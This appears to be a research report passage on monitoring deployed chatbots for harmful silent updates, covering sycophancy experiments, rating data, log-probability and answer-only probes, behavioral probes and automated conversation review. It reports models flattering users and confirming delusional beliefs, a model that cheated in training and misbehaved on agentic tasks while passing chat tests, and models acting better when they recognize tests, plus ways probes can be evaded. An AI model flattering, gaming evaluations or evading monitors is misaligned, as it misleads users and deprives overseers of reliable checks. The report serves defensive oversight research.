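*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a chatbot that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version designed to be sycophantic or one designed not to be. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than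 the other group did. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In an experiment with 804 people who read invented conflicts, the difference in quality was again 9%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Science* under the same title. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants, they found that even one conversation had an effect. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions as objective equally often, so they apparently could not tell when a chatbot was flattering them.

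Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They looked for conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written and regretting it. Users seem to rate a conversation poorly when they regret it, and they cannot regret it while they still believe what the model told them.

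This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But both kinds of evidence suggest that ratings can improve while behavior gets worse. A CUSUM that detects only rises in complaints would miss such a change.

A developer could run a second CUSUM to detect falls, and investigate any sudden improvement in ratings. That would at least flag an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o. It would also flag every update that users like for good reasons, so someone would still have to find out why the ratings had improved.

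### Harms that users cannot see or do not report

Users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a database command that should delete inactive accounts but is missing one condition, so it deletes every account. The command still looks normal. The Codex bug that lasted 100 days was also hard to notice, because the tools kept working, only more slowly.

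Bad medical advice can be just as hard to recognize. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had a language model check medical answers for harm. Other researchers had written the answers to be subtly harmful, but the model labeled only 77% of them harmful. A patient who is not looking for mistakes would probably miss more.

Other users are too unwell or too isolated to complain. Sharma and colleagues also studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. In some conversations, Claude told users who believed they were being watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Most users who had adopted such beliefs kept believing them, so they had no reason to report a fault.

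These harms can also be too rare to noticeably affect the daily count. Severe distortion of a user's beliefs was possible in 0.076% of the conversations, which would be 760 a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations. If an update doubled that number and users rated 2% of conversations, as the Google developers did, the chatbot's developer would get about 15 extra ratings a day, many of them favorable.

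### Log-probability tracking

In an active probe, someone sends the deployed model the same test at regular intervals and checks whether the answers have changed, so detection does not depend on users. The cheapest probes detect almost any change in the model, harmful or not.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a probe that consists of the letter "x". It works through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach a model. Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens as well as the answer, in the form of natural logarithms. The method has four steps:

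1. Send "x" every hour, request one token, and save the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates.
2. Average each candidate's log probability over 24 requests, because the values fluctuate even when the model is the same. The fluctuation comes partly from other users' requests, which the server processes at the same time.
3. Compare these averages with those from the next 24 requests, and average the absolute differences. The result is the score, S.
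4. Report a change if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate token | First 24 requests | Next 24 requests | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| "It" | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| "X" | −3.0 | −4.2 | 1.2 |

Here S is 3.3/3 = 1.1, just above the minimum, even though the probability of "The" has fallen from 67% to 20%. A change therefore has to be fairly large to cause an alert. The rule is strict to limit false alarms, because checking 189 models every hour means about 4,500 tests a day.

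In the laboratory, the researchers used a more sensitive test on 290 altered versions of five small models. It scored the altered model higher than the original 91.5% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). It could detect a single step of additional training but was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the model much less. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for each endpoint (one model at one provider). Asking the same 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 and work slightly less well.

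Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Their monitoring would detect a large change within about a day, much sooner than most streams of complaints would.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

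The method has other limits. It needs log probabilities. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, only 23% returned them. A provider could also recognize the probe and answer it with an old version of the model. And the method cannot detect a change that does not affect the first token, such as one that only makes answers end sooner.

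A fault that affects few requests would also be hard to find. When Anthropic's routing bug was misdirecting 0.8% of requests, 24 hourly probes would have had about a one-in-six chance of including at least one misdirected request, and one unusual value in 24 would hardly change the average. Anthropic could have solved this by sending a probe to every group of servers, but an outsider cannot choose which server handles a request.

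### A probe that needs only the answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test models that do not return probabilities by using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum, so that the model always picks the most likely token. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations determine which one the model returns, and even a slight change in the model can make it return the same one every time. A small change would not alter the answer if one token were clearly ahead.

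To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each and keep those that get different answers. They then send each of the kept prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, they send five of these prompts three times each and compare the answers with that record.

One prompt alone would be unreliable. If two tokens are evenly tied, three requests will all return the same token 25% of the time, which looks like a change. If the prompts behave independently, this happens with all five only about once in 1,000 times. A real change that breaks a tie is very unlikely to be missed, because the 50 earlier answers almost certainly include both tokens.

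In laboratory tests on nine models, the method gave the altered model a higher score than the original about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that also used only the answers cost $67 and reached 88%. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper and slightly more accurate where available.

The researchers also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if a new pattern lasted at least four days, and found eight. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider Together AI had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The eight changes are equivalent to 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study, but these endpoints were inexpensive and the rule for counting a change was different. In a separate search, the researchers found suitable prompts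 for only about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

Other probes identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy. The random-number test that some users tried on GPT-6 Astra is another. These tests are well suited to checking an accusation that a company has secretly substituted a weaker model. They are less useful for detecting a small change within one model, because they average out the variation in its answers.

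Outsiders who run any of these probes through an API may also be testing a different model from the one in the chatbot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that offer both, and none disclosed which version its chatbot was using. A chatbot also has its own system prompt, so a probe sent through the API would have missed the line that limited the length of Claude Code's messages and the prompt changes behind Grok's failures on X.

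### Probes that measure behavior

To find out whether a change is harmful, a developer has to ask the model questions that reveal harmful behavior. Kaplan built a test that also measures its own precision. It has 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, 30 on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Each of the first 60 questions comes in six wordings. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not aligned.

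Kaplan first asked every version of a model each question twice, to see how often an unchanged model appeared to change. On the questions about resources, the two sets of answers differed significantly in two of 40 cases, about the number expected by chance with 95% confidence intervals. He then created harmful versions by training two small models on medical advice, varying the share of bad advice from none to all.

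The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 to 11 percentage points for the first two sets of questions and 11 to 23 for the harmful requests. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions. A more accurate scorer would hardly help, because most of the random variation comes from the model under test.

The results depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering. After training in which 75% of the advice was harmful, one model gave aligned answers to the questions about resources almost as often as a version trained only on good advice when it could reason first. Without reasoning, the difference was 30 percentage points. The same model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning and 42% without. A developer that tests a model only at its default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when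 someone turns reasoning down to save money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

A single overall score can also hide a harmful change. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behavior, a model trained only on bad advice had its overall score fall by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its score on seeking resources fell by about 18 points.

Measurements of a model's internal activity were more sensitive but less specific. Training on good advice alone moved the internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding bad advice did afterward. An alert based on that measure would show that training had changed the model, but someone would still have to check whether the change was harmful.

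Kaplan tested neither large commercial models nor real updates, so the detection limits may not apply to either. His questions also looked like test questions, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Some evidence suggests that behavioral probes can find changes in a commercial product. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The product's name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

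A test for sycophancy could use 2,000 posts that Cheng and colleagues collected from a Reddit forum. In each post, the writer describes a conflict in which readers judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested responded that the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. A developer could give its model the same posts before and after every update. If the answers are independent, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 51% to about 55%, even if users liked the new answers.

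### Automated review of real conversations

Probes use questions that someone wrote in advance, but a developer can also examine what the model tells real users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that does this without letting staff read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues used it in four steps:

1. A small language model removes conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
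2. A larger model rates the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm.
3. The larger model writes a short description of the relevant behavior in each conversation.
4. The system groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group, leaving out details that could identify anyone.

In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

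This method can measure harms that are far too rare for complaints or a short list of probes to reveal. If the rate of severe distortion doubled from 0.076% to 0.152%, a developer would need about 31,000 conversations from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A chatbot with a million conversations a day reaches 31,000 in less than an hour.

The calculation assumes that the model flagging conversations makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000, more than half of the flagged conversations before the update would be false positives, and the developer would need about 58,000 conversations from each period, which is still feasible. The larger danger is that a news story or a new group of users could change what people talk about, which could raise the rate even if the monitored model had not changed.

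Sharma and colleagues had this difficulty in a study of a year of rated conversations. Potentially harmful conversations became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of two new Claude models. But the rise was spread over several months, and the researchers could not attribute it to any release. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Comparing users with and without an update during a staged rollout would have removed most of this uncertainty.

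The analysis used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A developer that wants a baseline should therefore run the review every day and save the counts. The review covers one conversation at a time, so it misses what a user does afterward unless the user comes back and mentions it. Outside researchers cannot run it without access to the conversations.

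### Combining the sources

Each source provides information that the others lack.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | That people have noticed a problem | Harms that users like or cannot see; the cause |
| Probes for any change | That a model has changed, and roughly when | Whether the change is harmful |
| Behavioral probes | That a particular kind of behavior has become worse | Behavior that nobody thought to test; small changes |
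| Automated review | How common a known harm is in real use | The cause; what users do afterward |

It makes sense to run the cheapest probe most often. When it detects a change, the developer can check its release log for a matching entry and run the slower behavioral probes. If there is no entry, the change may be an accident, such as a faulty server setting. An outside researcher can use the probe to date an unannounced update, which makes complaints easier to interpret.

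Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for how a company should respond to changes in a model. A large shift in the model's abilities or in what it refuses to do would require a full new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require public disclosure. They do not settle how large a shift must be to require a new evaluation.

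A confirmed change should also lower the alert threshold for complaints for a while, because a regression is more likely just after a change. Suppose that a regression begins on one ordinary day in 500 but follows one in ten confirmed changes. For an alert to be right about half the time, the complaint counts normally have to be about 500 times as likely with a regression as without one. After a confirmed change, they have to be only nine times as likely. The threshold falls from 6.2 to 2.2 on the logarithmic scale that CUSUM uses. In the earlier example, where reports rise from 200 to 230 a day and the variance is four times the mean, the expected delay would fall from more than 11 days to about four.

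The lower threshold should apply only to complaints received after the change, and it should expire after a few weeks. Otherwise a developer that edits its prompts every few days would never return to the normal threshold. The lower threshold should also apply to only a few broad categories. In each category, a harmless change has up to a one-in-nine chance of eventually causing a false alarm at this threshold, so with 100 categories each harmless change could cause about 11 false alarms.

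A probe that finds no change should have less influence than one that finds a change. Finding no change would have supported the Codex team's conclusion that many complaints came from changes in how people used the tool. But probes can miss changes to prompts and routing, so such a result is not a good reason to ignore a large rise in complaints.

False alarms add up across sources, as they do across complaint categories, and behavioral probes can produce many. If a developer ran Kaplan's three sets of questions daily and treated every result outside a 95% confidence interval as an alert, it would get about one false alarm a week.

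Requiring two sources to agree has the opposite effect. If two sources each have a 1% daily chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, both will give false alarms within three days of each other only about once every four years. But their errors may not be independent, since a news story about chatbots and delusions could increase both complaints and conversations about delusions. The rule would also miss harms that users do not complain about if only the behavioral probe detects them, as might happen with a sycophantic update. A clear result from that probe should therefore be enough to start an investigation, while weak results from several sources could be combined.

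### Whether good probes make user reports unnecessary

Probes are fast and cheap to run, and they work even when users are happy with a harmful change. So for harms that developers already know about, such as sycophancy, improving probes is mostly a better use of their effort than counting complaints.

The argument is much weaker for faults that nobody expected. A probe that starts a new conversation would not have triggered the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Kaplan cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. After more safety training, the model behaved well on chat questions but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Developers may also adjust a model to do well on a fixed set of questions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping some secret, but they expect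 this to only reduce the problem.

Language models that score the answers also miss some errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between a corrected answer and one that still contained an error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, but only 72.2% when it had needed a user's complaint. Kaplan argues that a scorer's mistakes mostly cancel out when it judges the same model before and after an update. That is true of steady biases, but not of a new kind of error that the scorer cannot recognize.

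Outsiders may also need permission to run probes, while users can complain without it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine AI companies have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it.

Developers can also learn from reports what to test next. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process only after the update was public.
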